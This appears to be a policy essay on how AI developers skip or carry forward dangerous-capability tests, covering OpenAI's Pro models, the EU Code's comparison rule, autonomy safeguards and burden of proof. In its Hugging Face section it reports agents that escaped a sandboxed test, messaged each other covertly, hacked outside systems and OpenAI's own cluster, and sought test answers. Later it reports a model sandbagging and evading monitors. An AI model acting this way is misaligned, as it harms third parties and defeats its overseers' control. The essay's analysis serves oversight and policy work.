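In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was a large improvement on GPT-4o, the model many customers were using. It solved about 55% of the problems on a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's launch figures. It was clearly weaker than o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a system card. OpenAI's explanation was therefore reasonable as a comparison with its best model, but much less so as a comparison with what people already had.

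The comparison with o3 may well have been enough to show that GPT-4.1 posed no new severe danger, and OpenAI could have published it in a page. But a system card also covers matters on which a weaker model can easily be worse, such as how often it produces harmful content. When OpenAI compared the fast model gpt-5-main with the older GPT-4o, it found declines that nobody could have inferred from a ranking by ability. The new model was worse at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and both differences were statistically significant, although reviewers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

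### The same model with more computing

OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models, which use the same underlying model but spend extra computing on parallel work on each question. With GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and did not repeat those tests. It made an exception for biology, because the extra computing can raise some scores and the ordinary version was already close to the High threshold. It applied its High safeguards for biology to both versions.

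In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Critics objected that Pro was probably the strongest system available for some kinds of biological research and hacking, and that no outsider could tell whether OpenAI had tested it. They at first treated Pro as a separate model, but later corrected this. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. They wanted to see the evidence so they could check OpenAI's judgment and track how fast dangerous abilities were improving.

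OpenAI has a decent argument. Anybody can roughly imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. If OpenAI tested the ordinary model thoroughly enough to allow for this, it has already covered Pro. Some of its tests allow for it, such as the capture-the-flag exercises, where one success in 12 tries is enough. CVE-Bench counts single tries, so its results are much weaker evidence about Pro.

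Extra tries can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems on an average try, and a Pro version makes 16 independent tries at each. If all the problems are equally hard for the model, the Pro version would solve 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, of them at least once. The share is lower if some problems are harder than others. If the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, the share is still 10% after 16 tries.

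Real tests fall in between. AISI's results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) include success rates on expert-level cyber tasks for one try and for five:

| Model | One try | Five tries | Five tries if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% | 99.6% |

The margins of error are wide, between 13 and 20 points, but extra tries clearly helped, and by less than the formula allows.

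The system also has to recognize the right answer when it produces one. If it does so only half the time, the 81% drops to about 41%. A program can check whether an exploit works, but checking advice about a laboratory procedure depends on the system's own judgment or the user's, so extra tries probably help someone making a pathogen less than they help a hacker.

Seven weeks after the dispute, OpenAI did more of this testing with GPT-5.5. It still generally treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computing could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the ordinary version fell short of the 80% expert baseline, while Pro scored 81.67%, or 49 of 60 questions, one more than the baseline. In biochemistry, the ordinary version improved on GPT-5.4 by 1.35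 points and Pro by 8.29, both well below the 30% jump that OpenAI had set in advance as a reason to investigate further.

These results had no practical effect because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. If OpenAI had been using the tacit-knowledge test to rule out High, relying on the proxy would have led to the wrong conclusion about Pro, though by the narrowest possible margin.

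OpenAI handled the Critical threshold in cybersecurity better. To test whether GPT-5.5 reached it, the company had the model try many lines of attack in parallel against browsers and other hardened software, in runs lasting days. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. Because the test already used heavy parallel computing, its result is much stronger evidence about Pro than a score from single tries.

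When OpenAI updated its models in August, it measured dangerous capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities" (*GPT-5.6 August Updates*). Maximum effort is the right setting, but the result, like any test score, is a lower bound.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a formal procedure for such comparisons. A company that signs the Code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, for each systemic risk separately. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron wants to release a smaller model, Egret, and rely on Heron's test results.

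1. Heron has to qualify as a reference model. Either it was on the market before the Code came out, or the developer took it through the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how Heron works and what safeguards it has, which the Code takes for granted with a company's own models. It must have no other reasonable grounds for thinking that Heron's risk is unacceptable.
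2. The developer must not foresee any materially different way in which Egret could cause the harm.
3. Egret must score no higher than Heron on every relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
4. There must be no known difference between the two that could be expected to increase the risk. This covers architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and also "affordances", such as the tools and computing that a model can use. The developer has to leave a margin for measurement error and for what it does not know about the reference model.

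The developer still has to assess Egret. It is mainly excused from outside scrutiny, as it need not have independent evaluators test Egret for that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the comparison holds for every systemic risk, it is also excused from updating its report to the AI Office every six months, which the Code otherwise expects for a company's most capable models.

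This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise. Few organizations can test a model for help with weapons, and confirming that a small model is weaker than a large one leaves them less time to test the large one. Repeated outside testing would burden smaller companies most. The rule also requires more than companies usually offer. OpenAI's sentence about Luna compares scores, which is roughly the third step, but doesn't address whether Luna might be dangerous in a different way. Under the rule, OpenAI would also have had to address the fourth step for GPT-5.4 Pro, since that step covers differences such as extra computing.

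The fourth step also covers reference models that are safe only because of their safeguards. If Heron can help make weapons but has strong monitoring, the developer can't call Egret safe by comparison unless it has similar protection, even if Egret is somewhat weaker.

The first and third steps have weaknesses. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can qualify as the reference even if it was never assessed under the Code. Light-weight benchmarks can also miss important differences. On capture-the-flag scores alone, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have passed as similar to its larger relative, and only the slower network tests showed that it was better at breaking in. Small gains could also add up. If each of five new models scored two points higher than the one before, and each served as the reference for the next, the last would be ten points above the original, the only model that outsiders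 had tested. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the original.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risk was not acceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for Egret or do the work it skipped.

### Results carried forward in time

A company also relies on a comparison when it tests one model and then releases improved versions without repeating the full tests. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels. These are meant to warn it that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company is in effect counting on its successors to stay below the critical level until that assessment.

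Whether a model below a company's alert threshold can safely skip tests depends on how far that threshold is below the dangerous level and how long the company waits between tests. In METR's tests, which are mostly about software, the length of task that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. At that rate, it grows about 3.2-fold in six months (2^(6/3.6)). If danger began at tasks of 40 hours, a company that tested every six months would need an alert threshold of about 12.6 hours, while one that tested every three months could set it at 22 hours. The successors of a model at 15 hours would reach 40 hours in about five months.

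Nobody outside Google can make this calculation for its models, because the company publishes neither the width of the gap nor an interval in months. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. There can be good reasons for that, such as a test that turned out to be too easy, but the company would already know the result when it changed the threshold.

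Trends in software tasks may not apply to biology, and progress in a single dangerous capability can be much less smooth than a doubling time suggests. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex solved no challenges on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage cyber test, in February 2026. GPT-5.4, released in March, solved 5, and by late April GPT-5.5 had solved 7 of 11, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. A developer that had ruled out this skill in February and planned to check again in August would have missed all of these gains.

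Anthropic's first policy required the company to test at least every three months and to show that a model had a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and could not predict such buffers with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer. It also extended the interval to six months because the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

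The missed deadline was trivial, and a rushed test that leaves out best-of-several sampling is poor evidence however recent it is. Critics could still see the longer interval as a company loosening a rule after breaking it. But the longer interval is safe only if progress is slow enough. Anthropic illustrates baseline progress with ninefold growth in effective compute per year. At that rate, successor models would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, as METR's central estimate suggests it recently has at Anthropic, they would use it up in about five months, before a six-monthly test was due.

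### When an exclusion should expire

A single interval for every hazard makes little sense, since a model far below a threshold can safely wait longer than one just under it. Where progress can be measured as a doubling time, a rough expiry date follows from the distance:

months until successors reach the threshold ≈ doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a developer whose model is at an eighth of the dangerous level has nearly 11 months before its models reach that level, and one whose model is at half the level has 3.6 months. The developer should retest well before then, because the full tests take time and a single release can jump ahead of the trend. Nobody has a comparable growth rate for biology, so the retest date there would have to be a cautious guess.

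This calculation applies to a line of improving models. The weights of a model already on sale do not change, so an exclusion for it goes out of date more slowly, as users find better prompts and tools. Some changes should end the exclusion immediately. Microsoft repeats its deeper assessment after material changes to a deployed model's risk, and gives the ability to fine-tune the model as an example. A large increase in parallel computing, as with the Pro models, should also end the exclusion.

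An exclusion based on a comparison with another model can also fail when nothing about the excluded model has changed. OpenAI skipped the Critical-level biology tests for Luna because of how it compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone showed that Sol was more capable in biology than its tests suggested, the case for skipping Luna's tests would fail too, and OpenAI would have to run them. The EU's six months is a long time to keep selling a model after its exclusion has failed, although arranging outside tests takes time. A developer could shorten the delay by recording which exclusions depend on which reference models, and running its own tests as soon as a reference model no longer supports an exclusion.

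Preparing for an exclusion to fail often takes less effort than trying to predict when it will fail. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6, although its policy required a case addressing such risks only once a model crossed the threshold.

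## Safeguards said not to be triggered: OpenAI and long-range autonomy

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and rated it High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating requires several safeguards. For example, before using such a model on a large scale internally, the company has to guard against misalignment, the possibility that the model acts against its developer's intentions. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

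OpenAI released the model without claiming to meet this requirement. In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that every model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

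This defence holds only if the framework contains a condition about autonomy and the model did not meet it. Anyone can check the first point by reading the April 2025 framework, but checking the second requires evidence about the model.

The exclusion made a practical difference. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal coding work for five months and thought the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had done its work and could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

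### The wording of the framework

The framework's table lists the risk for each capability threshold in one column and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cyber ability include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI takes its condition from the risk column, where it warns that models able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

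OpenAI's reading has some logic. Under the framework, the company first works out how a risk could arise and then chooses safeguards to prevent it. If a model can do this kind of damage only by acting alone for long periods, a model that can't act alone for that long doesn't need safeguards against it.

However, OpenAI did put conditions in its list of safeguards, such as "for external deployment" on the item about misuse, and could have added one about autonomy. The framework also covers models that lack autonomy. An appendix gives five kinds of argument that OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. The first is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. On this reading, OpenAI can use a model's low autonomy to meet the requirement, but the requirement still applies.

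Under either reading, OpenAI might add no new protection to a model with low autonomy, but the evidence it would need depends on the reading. If the requirement applies only to autonomous models, OpenAI can go ahead as long as it has seen no sign of autonomy. If low autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement, OpenAI needs tests showing that the model can't act alone.

| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it supports |
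|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber ability | Protection against misalignment, with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Risks of High cyber ability | A model that escapes OpenAI's controls and also has long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area | Either |
| Appendix on misalignment | Lack of autonomy, backed by tests, as one way to show that safeguards are sufficient | The critics' |

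The entry on long-range autonomy seems to support OpenAI's position, because it makes autonomy the trigger for a report. But the entry covers all three tracked areas. Even if High cyber ability alone were enough to trigger the requirement, the entry would still extend it to autonomous models rated High in biology or AI research.

The best evidence that the wording was ambiguous predates the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that High cyber ability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, but that long-range autonomy might also be required, and he called the framework unclear on this point. He describes OpenAI as very untrustworthy on safety, so he had no motive to make excuses for it. The critics' reading still fits more of the framework's text.

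The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI has a procedure for changing the framework and promises to review it at least once a year, so it could have clarified the wording at any time in the previous ten months. Instead, it did so in the system card of the first model that the requirement would have affected. The note may describe what OpenAI had always meant. But a company's account of its intentions is weak evidence when it needs those intentions to justify a release, and drafts from April 2025 showing the same intentions would be much stronger evidence.

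### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Under the framework, a model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a series of actions long enough to realize a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and can trick people where the plan requires it. Being able to work through the night on a programming task would not be enough.

OpenAI said that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, so it had relied on proxy tests. The only one it named was TerminalBench, the set of command-line tasks. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the model's score as 77.3%, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. A leading score is odd evidence that a model lacks autonomy, though it may be compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, since command-line tasks are much easier than an unsupervised attack.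 OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

Other results in the system card suggest more autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks pointed to "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model had to keep an attack going over unreliable connections, which no earlier model had managed consistently. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours. The model can work for that long because it condenses its earlier work as it goes.

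None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex met the definition. The government testers used their own cyber experts, and OpenAI does not report how much guidance those experts gave the model. The model failed on three of the 15 simulated networks and solved nothing on Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. That last result is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's position, though OpenAI did not use it in the passage on autonomy.

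When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, it said it could not rule out that the model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that can do that comes close to having long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it. The abilities aren't identical, since an automated attack might be short and not involve deceiving people. Still, OpenAI treated the model as possibly able to run an attack when assessing the risk from outside users, but as lacking autonomy when assessing the risk to its own systems.

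OpenAI also applied different standards of proof. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. Mowshowitz, who praised the cybersecurity decision, argued that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy. The framework has no such rule for long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not break one. But the evidence left open whether the model had this ability, and a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may stay off until the ability is discovered in some other way.

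### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". When an OpenAI researcher criticized Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6, Calvin asked why the same criticism didn't apply at least equally to OpenAI's finding on autonomy.

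OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on proxy tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Expert judgment is reasonable evidence where no good test exists, but outsiders can't tell how much weight to give it without knowing what the experts looked at. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members.

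Mowshowitz believed that OpenAI had broken the law, but he also saw a drawback in enforcing it, because OpenAI would be punished for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company that had never promised safeguards against misalignment would not have faced this complaint. This is a good reason to be lenient with companies that correct their frameworks openly, though it would have helped OpenAI more if the company had made the correction before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

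### The Hugging Face incident

Five months later, other OpenAI models did much of what the framework had warned about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of it, meant to work separately, found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and began looking for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

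From July 10, the agents used leaked credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained more credentials and a limited amount of private data. Copies of Sol played a smaller part. From July 13, the agents also got into OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full control of a research cluster. No person directed them to do any of this.

The test itself contributed to the hacking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Some agents recognized that the hacking was wrong and refused to join in.

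OpenAI's security alerts did not detect the activity until July 19. The company was monitoring its models' reasoning in most internal coding work and many training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

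The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Those dates include the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warnings in May or most of the later activity inside OpenAI's network. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's account for the events left out.

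### What July can show about February

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, quickly connected the two events. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the model that hacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", and he asked where the safeguards were now. He is probably right about the July model. Its agents worked for days without direction and adapted their plans as they went. Because they also pooled their discoveries, the incident doesn't show that one copy could have done the same alone. But a company that runs many copies has to worry about what they can do together.

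The incident is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI began the training runs for the research model in May and June. METR later reported that the length of software tasks models can handle was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 2.6 times as long after five months. GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore have been well short of long-range autonomy in February even though its successors had it in July.

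The incident also does not show that the February exclusion caused the break-in. The disputed requirement covers "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI might not have counted a test as deployment. It could have fully met the requirement for its staff's everyday use of the models and still left the monitors off during the hacking test.

The stronger criticism is that OpenAI had no reliable way to tell when its condition was met. If only autonomous models need the safeguards, someone has to check each new model for autonomy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, disclosed that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, and the company paused access. Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, such a model would need safeguards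 against misalignment before large-scale internal use if it was also High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI has since introduced a simpler rule. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. The rule depends on general capability, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has long-range autonomy. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. For Astra, OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

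OpenAI took longer to change the framework's wording. In February, it had promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions. Six months later, it was still preparing the next version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Calvin and Johnston also thought the models behind the break-in appeared to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because one route to Critical requires working exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it would publish a report once its review was complete.

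### The missing loss-of-control tier

About six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which relates its practices to Californian and European rules. OpenAI identifies it as the framework that California law requires. One of its four risk categories is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers.

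| Tier | Ability to work alone | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

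Readers could have learned from a published tier roughly how autonomous OpenAI considered a model, the question it had answered in February with proxies and expert judgment. On September 14, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported a new complaint from the Midas Project. According to the complaint, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra since publishing the document, and had given no tier for any of them in any category.

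The gap matters little for cybersecurity and biology, because their top two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Anyone who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can place it in the top cyber tier. The framework has no equivalent rating for loss of control. The closest rating, for AI self-improvement, covers only part of the risk.

OpenAI's promise to assign tiers is less clear than the complaint suggests. Nolan and Forlini describe a commitment to assign each new model a tier in each category, but in the document OpenAI says only that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. It also says that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but those details need not include the tier itself.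 A reader would still expect some statement of what OpenAI had concluded about loss of control, particularly after July.

OpenAI did publish relevant evidence. It reported that Astra respected security boundaries better than Sol, but that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. This evasion resembles the description of Tier 2, although "sometimes" is weaker than the "reliably" in that description. Readers can therefore roughly guess the tier but can't compare their guess with OpenAI's judgment.

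OpenAI answered that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had described the two documents similarly in May. This explains why Astra has ratings under the older framework, but not why it has no loss-of-control tier under the newer one. There may be a good reason, for example that the tiers were too immature to use, and OpenAI could have given it in a sentence in the system card.

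Critics could examine the February note's interpretation, its claim about the model and some evidence, but they could only point out the September omission. If regulators pursued only the exclusions that companies explain, companies would have a reason to explain fewer of them.

Officials have shown more interest in the break-in than in either disputed exclusion. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency and accountability from OpenAI over the break-in (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). As of early December 2026, no enforcement action over the February note or the missing tiers is publicly known.

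## Who has to prove that a danger is absent

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy and no robust test that could have shown that it didn't. Whether the model needed more safeguards therefore depended partly on who had to produce evidence (the burden of proof) and how strong that evidence had to be (the standard of proof). OpenAI's framework left both unclear. When there isn't enough evidence, whoever has the burden of proof loses.

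California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) uses both ideas in its whistleblower protections. An employee who sues a developer for retaliation must first show by "a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that reporting a danger contributed to the punishment. The burden then moves to the developer, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The law puts no such burden on a developer that says its model isn't dangerous.

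Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, has failed a fairly good test for a dangerous ability, but there is still an 8% chance that it has the ability. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the ability is absent, it can't, and it has to add safeguards. If the developer only has to show that the ability is more likely absent than present, it can do so easily. Similarly, a critic can't show that the ability is probably present, but can show that there is at least a 5% chance of it. When both sides accept a probability, the outcome depends on the standard of proof and hardly at all on who has the burden. The burden matters when nobody can estimate the probability, because whoever has to prove something will then fail.

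### The case for putting the burden on developers

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains that because AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, and government bodies can then check their claims. An outsider who suspects that GPT-6 Luna is dangerous in biology can't retrain it or inspect its training data. If the outsider had the burden of proof, a developer could protect an exclusion by never running the test. Placing the burden on the developer makes missing evidence a problem for the party best able to obtain it.

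The developer also earns the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would avert a loss of $1 billion, SB 53's property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The test pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%. But a developer that expects to bear only $10 million of the loss would find the test worthwhile only if the chance were above 20%. Fines under SB 53 do little to close that gap, because the maximum is $1 million per violation, half the price of the test, though lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation might do more.

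The 0.2% figure assumes that running the test always prevents the loss. A real test misses some dangerous models, and the safeguards that follow don't always work. A test also does nothing to prevent the loss if the developer would release the model in the same way whatever the result. Safeguards are usually much more burdensome than tests because they affect users every day, so justifying them takes a higher probability of danger.

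| Decision | Cost | Possible loss | Worthwhile if the chance of the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test that is certain to avert the loss | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, followed by safeguards that work half the time | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| Add safeguards that work half the time | $50 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| Add the same safeguards against a larger loss | $50 million | $100 billion | 0.1% |

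The second row leaves out the cost of the safeguards themselves, which the developer would pay only if the test found something.

A dangerous ability doesn't guarantee a catastrophe, since somebody also has to use it. If one in ten models with Heron's suspected ability would lead to the loss, an 8% chance of the ability means a 0.8% chance of the loss. That chance is far too low to justify the safeguards if the loss would be $1 billion, but eight times the chance needed to justify them if it would be $100 billion. So a test result that justifies skipping the safeguards for one hazard can be much too weak to justify skipping them for another.

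For the larger loss, the developer would need to bring the chance that Heron has the ability below 1%. If that chance started at 5%, it would be roughly enough for Heron to fail a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. If it started at 30%, the test would have to be nearly perfect, and no developer has shown that it has such a test. This standard is easy to meet for models well behind the frontier and close to impossible for the strongest ones.

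None of these inputs is known precisely, and people who disagree about the starting probability will disagree about everything after it. But under most reasonable changes to the numbers, a test still costs far less than the possible loss. The argument for running a cheap test is much more secure than the argument for any particular safeguard.

### Objections

The most common complaint about giving developers this burden is that nobody can prove a negative. Barnett and Thiergart's argument that tests put only a lower bound on a model's ability supports this complaint, and requiring certainty would forbid every release. But a developer can give a justification that others can check without having to prove that the hazard is absent. The justification would name the hazard, explain why it was excluded, cite the evidence, and describe what would change the developer's mind. For Luna, OpenAI would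 have needed perhaps a paragraph linking the tests it ran to the ones it skipped.

A justification can still be worthless if it only rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made. Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety", and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers could end up producing them. They also think that much of the work on AI safety cases relies on the wrong kind of evidence, namely that the developer looked for problems just before release and found none. They say this would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

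Their criticism suggests a partial solution to the problem of proving a negative. A developer could support an exclusion with evidence about how it built the model, for example that it removed virology papers from the training data. But the comparison with engines has limits, because engineers choose what an engine will be able to do, whereas developers often discover a language model's abilities after training it. Good records of training would strengthen an inability argument but could not replace the tests.

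Where no valid test exists, even a modest standard of proof may be impossible to meet, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has to justify excluding nuclear weapons can't rely on test results, so it would have to point to something else, such as the materials and facilities that a weapon requires. If it had no such argument, it would need safeguards by default. That seems right for a danger that could plausibly cause mass death, but requiring it for every imaginable danger would be absurd.

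Developers can fairly object that the list of imaginable dangers has no end. The European Union's Code of Practice addresses this by setting a minimum. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber ability; and harmful manipulation. They must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks. For a hazard outside the fixed list, the burden could begin with the critic, who would have to describe a specific and plausible way the model could cause severe harm before the developer had to answer. The whistleblower rule in SB 53 shifts the burden in the same way. But critics can raise only the dangers they have thought of, and the developer may be the only party with enough access to notice a new one.

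Small companies have a better complaint, because tests cost them as much as they cost large ones. A $2 million test is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, and 20% for one with $10 million. SB 53 avoids this problem by putting its main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish its release date, languages and intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. This saves small companies money, but a developer's revenue doesn't determine how dangerous its model is. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation.

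Helping small developers with the cost would be better than exempting them based on revenue. Smaller signatories of the EU Code can ask the AI Office for help monitoring a model after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They can also rely on an already assessed model under the "similarly safe or safer" rule if they know enough about that model. A small developer whose model is far behind the frontier may need little more than a written justification, which costs much less than a full set of tests.

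The last objection is that caution denies useful tools to people who would do good with them, such as security defenders and biologists. If a developer must add safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, it will sometimes obstruct thousands of legitimate users to stop an attacker who could not have succeeded. This is a strong argument against some safeguards but a weak one against testing or explaining why a hazard or test was excluded, since neither restricts users. A developer can also reduce the damage by aiming safeguards narrowly and giving vetted users looser access. It can set a date to reconsider the safeguards too, because a precaution with no plan for further tests might last for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

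### Companies that acted without proof

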